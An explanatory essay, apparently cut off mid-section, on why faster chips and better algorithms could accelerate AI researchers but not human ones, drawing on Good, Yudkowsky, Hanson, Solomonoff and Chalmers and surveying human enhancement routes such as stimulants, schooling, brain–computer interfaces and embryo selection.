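# Why faster chips and better algorithms speed up an AI thinker but not a human

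## The claim and the background it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do that work better still, and progress speeds up sharply as a result. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) have in mind years' worth of advances arriving within months or less. A common objection is that people have always used their inventions to make better inventions, and growth has not exploded. The usual answer is that human inventions improved the tools but not the inventor's brain, whereas an AI runs on the chips and algorithms it helps to improve.

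Suppose a laboratory replaces its computer chips with new ones that do twice as much arithmetic per second. A human researcher there gets a faster tool, so a simulation that took ten hours now takes five, but the researcher still reads and reasons at the same pace. An AI system doing the same job gets the faster tool too, and it also does its thinking on those chips, so the laboratory can run it faster or run a second copy at the original speed. A better algorithm can have the same effect. If someone finds a way to run the AI with half the arithmetic, the AI has, in effect, twice as many chips to think with, while its human colleague gets an assistant that is cheaper to run.

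### Growth without an explosion

The software engineer and novelist Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in 2010, and Magnus Vinding quotes it at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Naam begins by arguing that greater-than-human intelligence already exists in groups of people who work together, often through electronic networks, using software and vast stores of recorded knowledge. Such groups advance science in ways no lone person could, and they improve their own means of working. His main example is the chip maker Intel, whose engineers design processors on computers. Better processors allow more sophisticated simulations and let the design software take over more of the engineers' work, which helps them design the next processor.

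So self-improving technology is not new. In a later essay, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam put Intel's collective brainpower at tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores. This self-improvement loop helped drive Moore's Law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do, but the time between doublings stayed roughly constant. Naam had also pointed out in 2010 that Google's and Intel's percentage growth slowed as they got bigger.

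Vinding goes further, arguing that human ingenuity is only one component of the system that designs and builds new machines, and that computer programs in that system already make calculations no person could make. Expecting a dramatic change once AI replaces the human component means assuming that human engineers are by far the main constraint on progress. Vinding doubts this and expects hardware production and energy to become the limits soon after the replacement.

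### What proponents say is different

The argument that sceptics are answering goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, and thought it more likely than not that one would exist by the end of the twentieth century.

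Good's paragraph doesn't explain why this should differ from Intel using its own chips to design new ones. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon came closer to an explanation in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), where they wrote that when a machine intelligence improves itself, "it improves the intelligence that does the improving." Vinding also quotes this passage.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that humanity's gains from agriculture, science and computers have compounded, but people could never use them to get larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level neural algorithms. Everyone who contributed to technological progress in recorded history had essentially the same brain, about 1,250 cubic centimetres in size and wired in the same general way. An AI could use its gains to increase the size and speed of its hardware and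 improve its algorithms. Yudkowsky presents this as the argument for the most explosive of three scenarios, and on that basis expects an AI's growth curve to run sharply above the human one.

The reply is that Intel's feedback loop improves the engineers' tools but not the engineers themselves. A better chip gives them better software, but they think about its output as slowly as before. Yudkowsky argued this point with a thought experiment about chip engineers who themselves run on chips.

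This contrast is slightly overstated, for two reasons. First, the number of human brains grew even though their design stayed the same. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recalls the economist Michael Kremer's finding that economic growth sped up over the last million years, with a growth rate roughly proportional to the size of the population. If more people produced more ideas, and those ideas helped feed more people, then humanity did have one way to turn its inventions into more thinking, and "steady growth" describes only the recent part of the record. Second, the difference between AI and older technologies may be one of degree. Chan and colleagues grant that better chips have long powered better chip-design tools. They think AI may differ in how much of the work of producing the next generation it does itself. While people still do most of that work, a faster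 AI speeds up only part of it.

### Models, training and chips

The AI systems here are language models. A language model is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on a very large collection of numbers, called weights. A developer starts with more or less random weights and trains the model by adjusting them little by little until the outputs are good. The long first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous quantity of text. The model predicts the next token (a unit of text, about a short word), and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights so that similar predictions would be better. The shorter stages that follow are called post-training. In one common kind, the model attempts mathematics or programming problems, and the training program adjusts the weights to make outputs like the successful attempts more likely.

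Running a trained model is called inference. The chips combine the text so far with the model's weights in a long series of calculations to produce one more token, add that token to the text, and repeat. An automated researcher (a copy of a model doing research that a person would otherwise do) does all its work this way, whether it is reading a colleague's code, proposing a change or deciding which experiment to launch. The weights ordinarily stay fixed throughout, though the model can take notes and consult them later.

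Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which AI chips do well. The supply of this arithmetic is usually called compute and is measured in operations. A large training run uses thousands of chips at once, can take three months or more according to Chan and colleagues, and produces one set of weights. Inference needs far fewer chips per copy. Because the weights are a file, a developer with spare chips can load the same file onto them and have another researcher identical to the one already working. Faster chips therefore let the developer train a better model in the same time and do more work with the model that already exists.

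An algorithmic improvement is a change of method that gets the same result from less compute, or a better result from the same compute. Ord mentions a 2022 case in which AI found a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the tables of numbers just described. For AI as a whole, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute needed doubles the efficiency. They use the text-prediction skill of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 as a simple gauge. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model to that level by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 each year.

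That figure is about training. A method that reduces the compute needed to train a model may not reduce the compute needed to run it. Inference efficiency is what matters for how fast an AI thinks and how many copies a laboratory can afford to run.

### Speed, number and quality

Better chips or algorithms can improve an AI researcher in three ways. They can make one copy work faster, so that a chain of reasoning that took an hour takes half an hour. They can let more copies work at once. Or they can produce a better model that picks more promising experiments or solves problems its predecessor could not. Chan and colleagues describe the same three improvements when they write of a "larger, smarter, and faster" automated workforce.

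Running an AI faster and running more copies of it both use the same supply of chips, so a developer can to some extent trade one for the other. William Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, worked through an example in reply to Naam. Imagine that the first AI with general human abilities needs 10,000 computers. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the same AI needs about 100 computers ten years later and a single one ten years after that. Someone with 10,000 computers could then run a whole population of such AIs, or perhaps one AI at up to 10,000 times the speed, without changing the AI's design. The speedup could be smaller because it is easier to divide new chips among many copies than to make one copy use them all at once. Hertling agreed with Naam that an overnight takeoff was unlikely, but argued that a gradual one would lead to much the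 same outcome.

Quality is harder to quantify. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth for automated researchers, while capability gains widen the range of research tasks that AI can do successfully. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because cheaper tokens can also lead to better answers from the same weights. Many developers now let a model use more compute on a problem when it answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents the spread of this practice.

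### A closed loop and an accelerating one

The proponents' reply contains two claims that are often made together. The first is that the loop closes for AI, meaning that progress in chips and algorithms feeds back into the researcher that produces it. The second is that a loop of this kind accelerates. One can accept the first claim and deny the second.

Cunningham and colleagues observe that arguably most technologies belong to some feedback loop, and that AI has long had loops of its own. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition, which requires the percentage growth rate of AI technology to keep rising while outside inputs, such as human researchers and the stock of chips, stay fixed. Whether this happens depends on how much the yearly addition to the technology grows when the technology's level doubles. If the addition also doubles, the percentage growth rate stays the same,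 which is ordinary exponential growth. If it more than doubles, the growth rate rises as the technology advances, and the loop sustains its own acceleration. If it less than doubles, the growth rate falls, although the technology may keep improving indefinitely.

By this standard, Intel's record looks weaker than "steady growth" suggests. Yudkowsky notes that the company put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of processors. The constant doubling time therefore came from both the feedback through better tools and a growing supply of people and capital, so we can't infer from it what the feedback would have done alone.

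A loop can also run with no human in it and still produce diminishing gains. Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of the intelligence wanted. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor 40% better than itself. That successor could improve on itself by only 19%, and the total gain would level off at a doubling of the first AI's intelligence. A blog post from CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a milder case. If the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, growth never stops but is only slightly faster than linear. Neither example is evidence about AI, because both depend on an assumed difficulty curve, and a different curve would give an explosion.

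Yudkowsky illustrates the threshold with the first man-made nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A splitting atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms, so the loop existed well before the pile was finished. Its behaviour depended on how many new neutrons each neutron led to on average. While that number was below one, the neutron count rose after each adjustment and then levelled off. At 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reaction down. Yudkowsky intends no analogy between uranium and intelligence, and the growth would also differ, since the neutron count grew at a constant percentage rate and an accelerating AI loop would not. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also places the start of the self-amplifying phase at a stability boundary rather than at a particular level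 of intelligence.

Good's argument has a gap here. His definition of ultraintelligence implies that a machine could design a better machine, but not that an explosion would follow. Cunningham and colleagues object to the word "unquestionably" because ideas may get harder to find or some step in the loop may hold back the rest. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, pointed out that an explosion also requires a given increase in a system's intelligence to yield an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky treats the size of that return as an open problem.

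In 2026, AI does part of the work of improving AI. AI tools routinely write training code, help design hardware and generate training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this feedback has been getting stronger but is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself.

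## Chip engineers who run on their own chips

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a December 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky tried to show how much the strength of a feedback loop matters. He was debating the economist Robin Hanson online about how quickly an AI might improve itself, and a reader, Tim Tyler, argued that Moore's Law was already a case of self-improvement because computers help design computers.

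### One bond, or reinvested interest

Yudkowsky starts with a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. A friend urges him to invest, so he buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. He spends the $500 too, and claims that his earnings are now raising his earning power. But they raised it only once, and his income will stay at $100,500 because he doesn't use any of it to buy another bond.

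If he starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest and puts 80% of the interest into more bonds, their value y grows at the rate dy/dt = 0.8 × 0.05 × y, or 4% a year. The bonds are worth about $148,000 after ten years and $711,000 after fifty. The salary and the single bond add the same amount each year however rich he gets, whereas the reinvested bonds add more each year because there are more of them.

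Yudkowsky suggests testing the strength of a loop by giving the man an unexpected $10,000 and watching what happens to his income. The money makes no lasting difference if he buys exactly $100 of bonds every year regardless, but if he invests half of any money he finds, he earns more in every later year. A man who invests 0.1% also has a loop, but it is so weak that any stronger loop would soon outgrow it.

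Yudkowsky puts the self-optimizing compiler in the same class as the single bond. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a chip, and a good one can make itself faster by compiling its own code. This works only once, because the faster compiler finds no optimizations that the slower one missed.

### Intel with the wrong computers

Yudkowsky then applied the windfall test to Intel. He imagined its 2008 engineers working with computers from 1998, or with computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the machines but not learn from how they were built. He guessed that the 18-month doubling time would become 19 months with the older computers and 17 with the newer ones. If chip progress depended tightly on the engineers' computers, the newer ones might cut the doubling time to 1.8 months. As far as he knew, Intel spent far more on salaries and factories than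 on computing, so computing power was probably not what held the engineers back. He had never worked there and invited corrections.

He got one from a commenter called Jed, who had worked at Intel and spent two years in process engineering, where the company develops its manufacturing methods. Jed thought the relationship between computing power and progress was probably close to linear. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest chains of circuitry, and engineers find those chains by simulating the physics. Better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. Intel also couldn't just replace fast processors with many slow ones, because few people could write software that ran well on many processors at once. Jed estimated that a design cycle would run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years ahead.

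Yudkowsky thanked him and admitted that he hadn't known how heavily chip design relied on physical simulation. But Jed's estimate also covered the manufacturing process, which affects how many transistors fit on a chip. Developing a new process takes a lot of physical experimentation that computers can't speed up, and Jed conservatively assumed that better computers would not shorten process development at all. By his estimate, Intel might have redesigned its chips hundreds of times faster while the transistor count, which Moore's Law originally described, doubled on much the same schedule.

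Tyler objected to the test. Even if Intel's chips do little for productivity inside Intel, they help the people who write its software tools, build its monitors and publish the material its engineers read online. Swapping the computers in one company leaves out these outside effects. A fairer test would have the whole world use 1998 computers, and the slowdown would surely be larger than a month per doubling. Yudkowsky had chosen a poor example of a feedback loop that was already weak, and his guess of 17 or 19 months deserves little weight. His main argument depends only on the contrast between these engineers and engineers whose own thinking speeds up.

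### Putting the engineers on the chips

Yudkowsky imagines that Intel's engineers are uploads, which are software simulations of particular human brains, detailed enough to behave as the original people did. The engineers run on the chips they design, and so does everyone else, including the customers who buy the chips and the investors who pay for the factories. The uploads have robotic hands and sensors that improve as fast as the chips do. Yudkowsky also assumes that the chips are nowhere near a physical limit and that a faster chip makes an upload think faster. He calls the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and uses it to isolate what happens when the researchers' speed depends on what they produce.

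Let s be the speed of the chips relative to the first chips, and let y be the number of years the researchers have worked, as they experience them. Human researchers experience one year per calendar year, so we can't tell from the record of chip progress whether speed depends on the date or on research time. Yudkowsky prefers research time, since chips improve because people work on them. He writes s = R(y), where the research curve R gives the chip speed reached after y years of research.

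An upload on a chip of speed s experiences s years in each calendar year. If t is calendar time, then

dy/dt = s = R(y).

If research improves chips exponentially, we can choose the unit of time so that R(y) = e^y. The equation becomes dy/dt = e^y, and its solution is

y = −ln(C − t),

where C is a constant that depends on the starting point. Chip speed is then s = 1/(C − t). As the date approaches C, the denominator shrinks to zero and the speed goes to infinity.

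The same result is easier to see in steps. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work take nine months on the calendar. The doubling after that takes four and a half months. These intervals keep halving and add up to 36 months, the total Yudkowsky gives in his 2013 paper. The sum assumes that the engineers stay on their old chips until each doubling is complete. If they move to better chips continuously, as in the equation, the first doubling takes 13 months and their speed becomes infinite after about 26.

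This loop easily meets the standard set out earlier for self-sustaining acceleration. When chip speed doubles, the amount added to it each year quadruples, because the same percentage gain now adds twice as much speed and the engineers do twice as much work in a year.

Yudkowsky notes that known physics doesn't allow infinite computation in finite time, so the research curve has to flatten at some point before C. But the scenario does pass the windfall test. If the uploads got chips from six doublings ahead, without any of the knowledge that went into them, their civilization would run 64 times as fast. If Intel's human engineers got computers from 2018, which are roughly a hundred times as fast, Yudkowsky guesses they would save one month in eighteen.

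The uploads might not notice the speedup, because their hands, colleagues and clocks have all sped up together. By those clocks, chip speed still doubles every 18 months, and only someone outside would measure an explosion. Yudkowsky remarks that a citizen would just see the planets slow down in the sky.

If the speed of sensors and manipulators limits research, Yudkowsky replaces R with R_sm, a curve that describes how fast they improve with the time spent using them, so the equation becomes dy/dt = R_sm(y). If robotic hands doubled in speed only every ten years of use, the stepwise sum would come to 20 years instead of three. If they never got faster, progress would not speed up, however quickly the engineers thought.

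### Slower research curves

The explosion came from the exponential research curve. With other curves, the same closed loop gives very different results.

| How chip speed rises when human researchers do the work | How it rises when the researchers run on the chips |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 18 months | Reaches infinity in about 26 months |
| By the same amount each year | Exponentially |
| With the square root of research time | By the same amount each year |
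| With the logarithm of research time | Slightly faster than the logarithm |
| Not at all | Not at all |

In the square-root case, chip speed is s = √(1 + y), where y is years of research time. After 24 years, human researchers would have chips five times as fast. Uploads would have chips 13 times as fast, but their yearly growth in speed would have fallen from 50% to about 4%. With a logarithmic curve, s = 1 + ln(1 + y), a century of work would bring human researchers to a speed of 5.6 and uploads to 7.4. Linear progress is the dividing line. If chip speed rises with a power of research time greater than one, the closed loop reaches infinite speed at a finite date, while with a power below one, speed keeps growing forever at a falling percentage rate.

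A temporary plateau matters less when the engineers run on their own chips. Yudkowsky imagines that human engineers would get stuck in 2020 and need ten years to find the next breakthrough. Uploads would also need ten years, but of subjective time. If they had started at human speed on 2008 chips, they would be thinking 256 times as fast by then, after eight doublings, so the stall would last two calendar weeks. Their speed would not get them past a permanent plateau, though. Yudkowsky told Hanson in the comments that a loop of this kind "can bottleneck for a billion years" if its output stays flat.

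He also wrote there that when returns are less than proportional, the closed loop will be slower than the original. His equation doesn't support this for artificial researchers who start at human speed. As long as chips never get worse, these researchers always think at least as fast as people, so they develop any given chip at least as soon as people would. The claim can hold if the first artificial researchers think more slowly than people.

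### What the history of chips can show

Chip speeds did rise exponentially, which looks like evidence for the top row of the table. In 2013 Yudkowsky argued that anyone who thinks the difficulty of improving chips rises steeply enough to prevent an explosion must also explain how human engineers made exponential progress, since such a steep rise should have made their progress slower than that.

The argument works if the engineers' resources stayed constant, but Intel's grew exponentially. Yudkowsky had acknowledged in *Underconstrained Abstractions*, a post from the same debate, that the record of Moore's Law might hide diminishing returns to that investment. Suppose that chip speed rises only with the square root of total research effort to date. If total effort grows a hundredfold, speed grows tenfold, and if effort keeps growing exponentially, so does speed, just as in Moore's Law. But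 a fixed number of engineers with fixed resources, running on their own chips, would make only the straight-line progress in the table's third row.

This is why it matters that Yudkowsky put the customers and investors on the chips too. In his scenario investment speeds up with everything else, so the uploads go through the whole history of Moore's Law, including its rising budgets, at an ever-faster pace. If only the engineers ran on chips, money and factories would still arrive at human speed. We can therefore infer little from the thought experiment about an AI laboratory in a human economy until we know how hard further progress is with resources held constant.

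Still, we can't assume that chips would keep improving at the old pace in calendar time no matter who designed them. Yudkowsky once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's Law continued along the same line past the point where a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky saw no reason why chips should get harder to make at exactly the rate needed to cancel the designers' extra ability.

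Yudkowsky's counterexample is a mind that runs a million times as fast as ours. He thinks this is physically possible, at least for thinking that doesn't have to wait on the outside world, because nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Such a mind would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be odd if it still took 18 months to produce its next generation of hardware. Factories and experiments might take up many of those months, but Yudkowsky is right that faster designers should shorten the process somewhat. He presents the 36-month calculation as a hint of this effect, not as a forecast.

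### Hanson's objections

Hanson thought the argument had a gap that the word "recursive" obscured. He pointed out that the word could mean accelerating growth, but then someone would still have to show that sped-up chip designers would count as recursive. It could also mean a loop in which each kind of growth encourages the next, but such loops are common and many don't accelerate.

He had given examples the day before in a post called *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, named after business plans that forecast a slow start and then soaring sales. One is the link between population and innovation described earlier. Another is cheaper transport, which allows a more specialized economy, including more specialized makers of transport. Economists' standard growth models contain many such effects, yet few nations or species ever have long periods of accelerating growth. In the comments he added that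 people take the easiest gains first, so returns tend to fall, and that being able to write down a model with an explosion in it is little evidence that one will happen.

Yudkowsky replied that by recursion he meant the difference between a system in which progress is a function of time, y = F(t), and a version of it in which the rate of progress is the same function of the progress already made, dy/dt = F(y). He agreed that the second version need not accelerate and that most AIs wouldn't. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, who pioneered computer tools meant to make people better at solving problems. Engelbart's inventions helped him invent, but the effect was too weak to produce further inventions that would speed him up again. Yudkowsky added that Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips."

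By this point the two mostly agreed on the mathematics, and both accepted that a closed loop can fizzle out. They disagreed about how much evidence one needs before assuming a steep research curve. Hanson had the stronger argument there, because we can't infer from the thought experiment how steep the curve is.

Hanson also complained that the model left out things that even the simplest growth models include. Economists normally start with a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. He argued that a model with only the speed of thought implicitly holds everything else constant. He preferred his own early model of an economy with computer-based workers. Yudkowsky found that model unhelpful because its workers became cheaper over time but never faster.

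He also thought that speed and number were too different to combine into one quantity. Ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, because much of science builds on the best earlier ideas. A laboratory whose chips have become a hundred times as fast can choose its own mix of speed and number. Yudkowsky reasoned that it will pick whatever works best, so the benefit must be at least as large as that of speeding up time a hundredfold.

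This is a good argument for treating speed separately, and Hanson allowed that a model could reasonably do so. But it assumes that a hundredfold speedup is possible. New chips may be easier to divide among many copies than to use to speed up one, and the laboratory's experiments may not speed up at all.

### More researchers, faster ones or smarter ones

More than twenty years before Yudkowsky's post, Solomonoff (1985) described a version of the closed loop that works by increasing the number of machines. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, he imagined machines with roughly human problem-solving ability joining the computer science community and making computing cheaper, so that the same budget buys more machines.

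Solomonoff used two equations, in which c is the size of the community, with the human community counted as 1, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. The first is dc/dt = qx, where q is yearly spending on machine scientists, so the community grows faster as computing gets cheaper. The second is d(ln x)/dt = Ac, so the percentage growth rate of x is proportional to the size of the community. He set A at 0.1733 so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. Once there are as many machine scientists as human ones, the cost halves every two years.

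Combining the equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + q. Because of the squared term, c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive level of spending. If a year's budget would buy as many machine scientists at the starting price as there are human scientists, that date is 4.6 years away. With a tenth of that budget, it is about 11 years away, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. Spending affects the date surprisingly little, since cutting it by 99% makes the wait less than five times as long.

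Solomonoff's example was the 11-year case, in which $10 million a year goes to machines after four decades of falling prices. He warned that an infinity in science usually means the equations no longer hold, and that his equations depended on new technologies continuing to lower the cost of computing. He still thought a community a hundred times as large as the human one was very likely within those 11 years.

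Each of Solomonoff's machines only has to add as much to progress as another human scientist would, which Yudkowsky denied. The machines don't have to think faster than people. In an afterthought to the article, Solomonoff went further and suggested that multiplying a machine's processing capacity by some factor would raise its scientific output by much more than that factor, because the parts of one large machine can share everything they know, while human scientists have to put their ideas into words.

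The version based on speed had appeared by 1996, when Yudkowsky wrote "Staring Into the Singularity". The essay assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the researchers experience them. Once AIs reach human level, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, approaching a limit four years out. The essay was mainly an attempt to show how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, according to Yudkowsky's announcement of it in *Sites* (1996). He later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends. In 2008 he used the calculation again, but only as an illustration.

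In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) distinguishes Good's intelligence explosion from what he calls a speed explosion, in which faster processors make their designers faster, and those designers produce the next processors sooner. He credits the speed argument to Solomonoff, and in a footnote adds the term "population explosion" for a rapid increase in the number of AI researchers. "Population explosion" describes Solomonoff's equations better than "speed explosion" does.

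Speed and intelligence can each grow explosively without the other. Yudkowsky's uploads get faster but no smarter, so he thought the scenario left out the interesting part of the problem. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's cranial capacity, but it can't do in four years what a person does in one, and a faster chimpanzee presumably still couldn't design a chip.

Speed and intelligence can also increase together. Chalmers imagines a machine that needs two years of its own time to build a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If this could continue forever, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years. If each gain in intelligence were half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence would level off about 21% above where it started. Speed could keep rising, and Chalmers thinks a large gain in speed with a limited gain in intelligence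 would still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

He applies the same distinction to uploads. A more accurate simulation of a brain is a better copy of the same person, but past a certain point it doesn't make that person more intelligent. Faster chips or more copies would let uploads do more research, including research on smarter systems. For the uploads themselves to become smarter, someone would need to find out which changes to a brain improve it.

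## What it takes to improve a human brain

An ordinary brain is harder to improve than an upload because nobody can move it to a faster machine. When a laboratory installs new chips, its human researchers still think with cells that send signals at about 100 metres per second at most. Nobody can open a researcher's brain as a file, edit it, or load one physicist's knowledge into another. People have still found several ways to make brains perform better, and some of these might one day give humans a feedback loop of their own.

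### How fast people think

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) put the speed of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a person at this rate picks one of about a thousand possible actions every second. Their first example is a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. They don't count how hard the typist hits the keys, because that doesn't change the text.

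People process information slowly even when they don't have to move their fingers. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded study it first and then turn it from memory. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the player spent about 5.5 seconds memorizing the cube's arrangement, which takes 65 bits to describe. That is about 12 bits per second. Record holders memorize shuffled cards at about 18 bits per second and binary digits at 5. The rates for speech and reading are higher, at roughly 30 to 45 bits per second, but the senses take in about a billion.

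According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit of 10 bits per second seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. That objection matters less for research, which depends mostly on deliberate thought. A bigger problem for comparisons with AI is that the figure measures only the choices that show up in behaviour and leaves out the computation behind them. A single neuron can transmit about 10 bits per second by itself. We therefore can't divide a chip's speed by 10 bits per second to find out how much faster an AI thinks.

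Nobody knows what causes the limit. Zheng and Meister doubt that noisy or redundant neurons cause it. They link it to the way people follow one train of thought at a time, although their senses handle thousands of signals in parallel. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. One explanation is that the first brains steered animals towards food, and an animal can move in only one direction at a time.

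A larger brain wouldn't necessarily be faster. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, notes that mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution while their rhythms kept similar frequencies. Thicker nerve fibres, which carry signals faster, may make up for the longer distances in a large brain. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles help set the pace, since muscle proteins work much the same way in all mammals. If Buzsáki is right, it would be hard to speed up thinking much without changing much else about the body.

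### Every person has to learn again

Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than four gigabytes. That much data would fit on a cheap memory stick, but nobody can copy it from one brain to another.

Jiang uses the example of transferring a pianist's skill to another person's brain. An engineer would have to reproduce a pattern of brain activity that also suited the second person's hands, muscle control, hearing and earlier practice. Transferring the ability to ride a bicycle poses a similar problem, because cyclists learn to balance by making errors, feeling them and correcting them. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could write plain facts into a brain.

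Books and lectures spread facts and methods, but each student has to absorb them at human speed. A laboratory that wants a second expert in a narrow subject must find one or spend years training one, while an AI developer with spare chips can load the same weights again to run a second copy of an expert model.

### Stimulant drugs

Drugs work on existing researchers within hours. Methylphenidate, best known as Ritalin, raises the levels of dopamine and norepinephrine, two chemicals that nerve cells use to signal. Doctors prescribe it for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and some healthy people take it to study.

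The evidence that methylphenidate improves cognition in healthy people is mixed. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* reports no effect on cognition across a wide range of doses and tests, though the drug made people feel better. Many participants scored at or near the maximum on the attention tests, so those tests could easily have missed an improvement. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier trials) by Dimitris Repantis and colleagues that found some benefit for memory but no significant gain in attention or executive function, which includes planning and self-control. *Pills or Push-Ups* reviews methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine and concludes that they work no better than exercise, sleep or computer training.

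Even a drug that worked well would do little to start a loop of self-improvement. A chemist who concentrates better after taking a pill may get more done that day, but the next day's pill only brings the same benefit again, like the single bond in Yudkowsky's example, which paid the same $500 every year. To improve further, the chemist would have to use the extra concentration to find a stronger drug, and developing a drug usually takes more than ten years.

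### Schooling and the rise in test scores

Schooling has a larger effect. IQ tests are scaled so that the average score is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raises scores by about one to five points.

Whole populations have improved too. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) found that average IQ scores rose by about 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013, or nearly 30 points overall. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect and usually credit some mixture of schooling, nutrition, health and familiarity with tests. Inventors in 2000 therefore had somewhat different brains from those in 1900, even if their genes were much the same. This complicates the claim that human inventions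 left the brain alone, because better food, medicine and schools all result from technological progress.

It is less clear that people became more intelligent in a general sense. Scores rose about twice as fast on tests of abstract reasoning as on tests of acquired knowledge, and the gains have slowed in recent decades. In Norway, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found that scores fell among men born after the mid-1970s. Scores also fell from older to younger brothers, which points to a change in the environment.

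Better schooling leads to still better schooling, since educated people become teachers and write better textbooks. But each round takes most of two decades, and each new class of students has to start from the beginning. Adding years of school also leaves fewer years for research.

### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface records activity in the nervous system and turns it into commands for a machine, or sends signals from a machine into the nervous system. It looks more like installing new hardware than the other routes do. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink is meant to let people keep up with AI, because "we have a bandwidth problem" and fingers are too slow.

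The brain-computer interfaces that Zheng and Meister describe are slower than fingers. A 2021 system decoded a paralysed patient's intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. A 2023 system decoded intended speech at up to 62 words a minute, about half the speed of Zheng and Meister's typist. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, published in 2026, tested a commercial pointing device and found that people managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second with it, compared with about 5 or 6 with a mouse.

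Interfaces like these can greatly help people who can't speak or move, and they will probably get faster. But healthy researchers would benefit from a channel faster than speech only if they thought faster than they could speak. Zheng and Meister think people only feel as if they do. They predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would serve him just as well. Even Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published by the implant maker Paradromics, accepts that perception and behaviour stay below 50 bits per second across many tasks.

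Jiang is more cautious, because all these measurements come from people using their natural bodies. A faster internal stream of plans might exist that nobody has measured. But Jiang expects the benefits to shrink as the number of electrodes grows, because an interface can pick up a word the user has only considered, and the user still needs time to decide whether to say it.

A good brain-computer interface could save a researcher some typing without speeding up the reasoning. It could also connect the researcher to an AI, but then the AI would do the fast part of the thinking. Upgrades are also slow because implants need surgery and clinical trials. Zheng and Meister mention retinal implants whose makers went out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

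### Choosing among embryos

The routes so far leave a person's genes alone. Embryo selection lets parents choose among the gene combinations that chance has produced, without editing any genes. During in vitro fertilization (IVF), a clinic fertilizes several eggs outside the body. A company then reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the estimated effects of many small genetic differences to get a polygenic score. The clinic can implant the embryo with the highest score for whatever trait the parents care about.

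The average gain is easy to calculate:

gain = i × s.

Here s is the spread (standard deviation) of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos, and i is how many standard deviations above average the best embryo is expected to be. If predicted IQ follows a bell curve, i is 0.56 with two embryos, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. The expected gain from choosing among a hundred embryos is therefore only 63% larger than from choosing among ten. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* treats ten as about the most a couple can expect.

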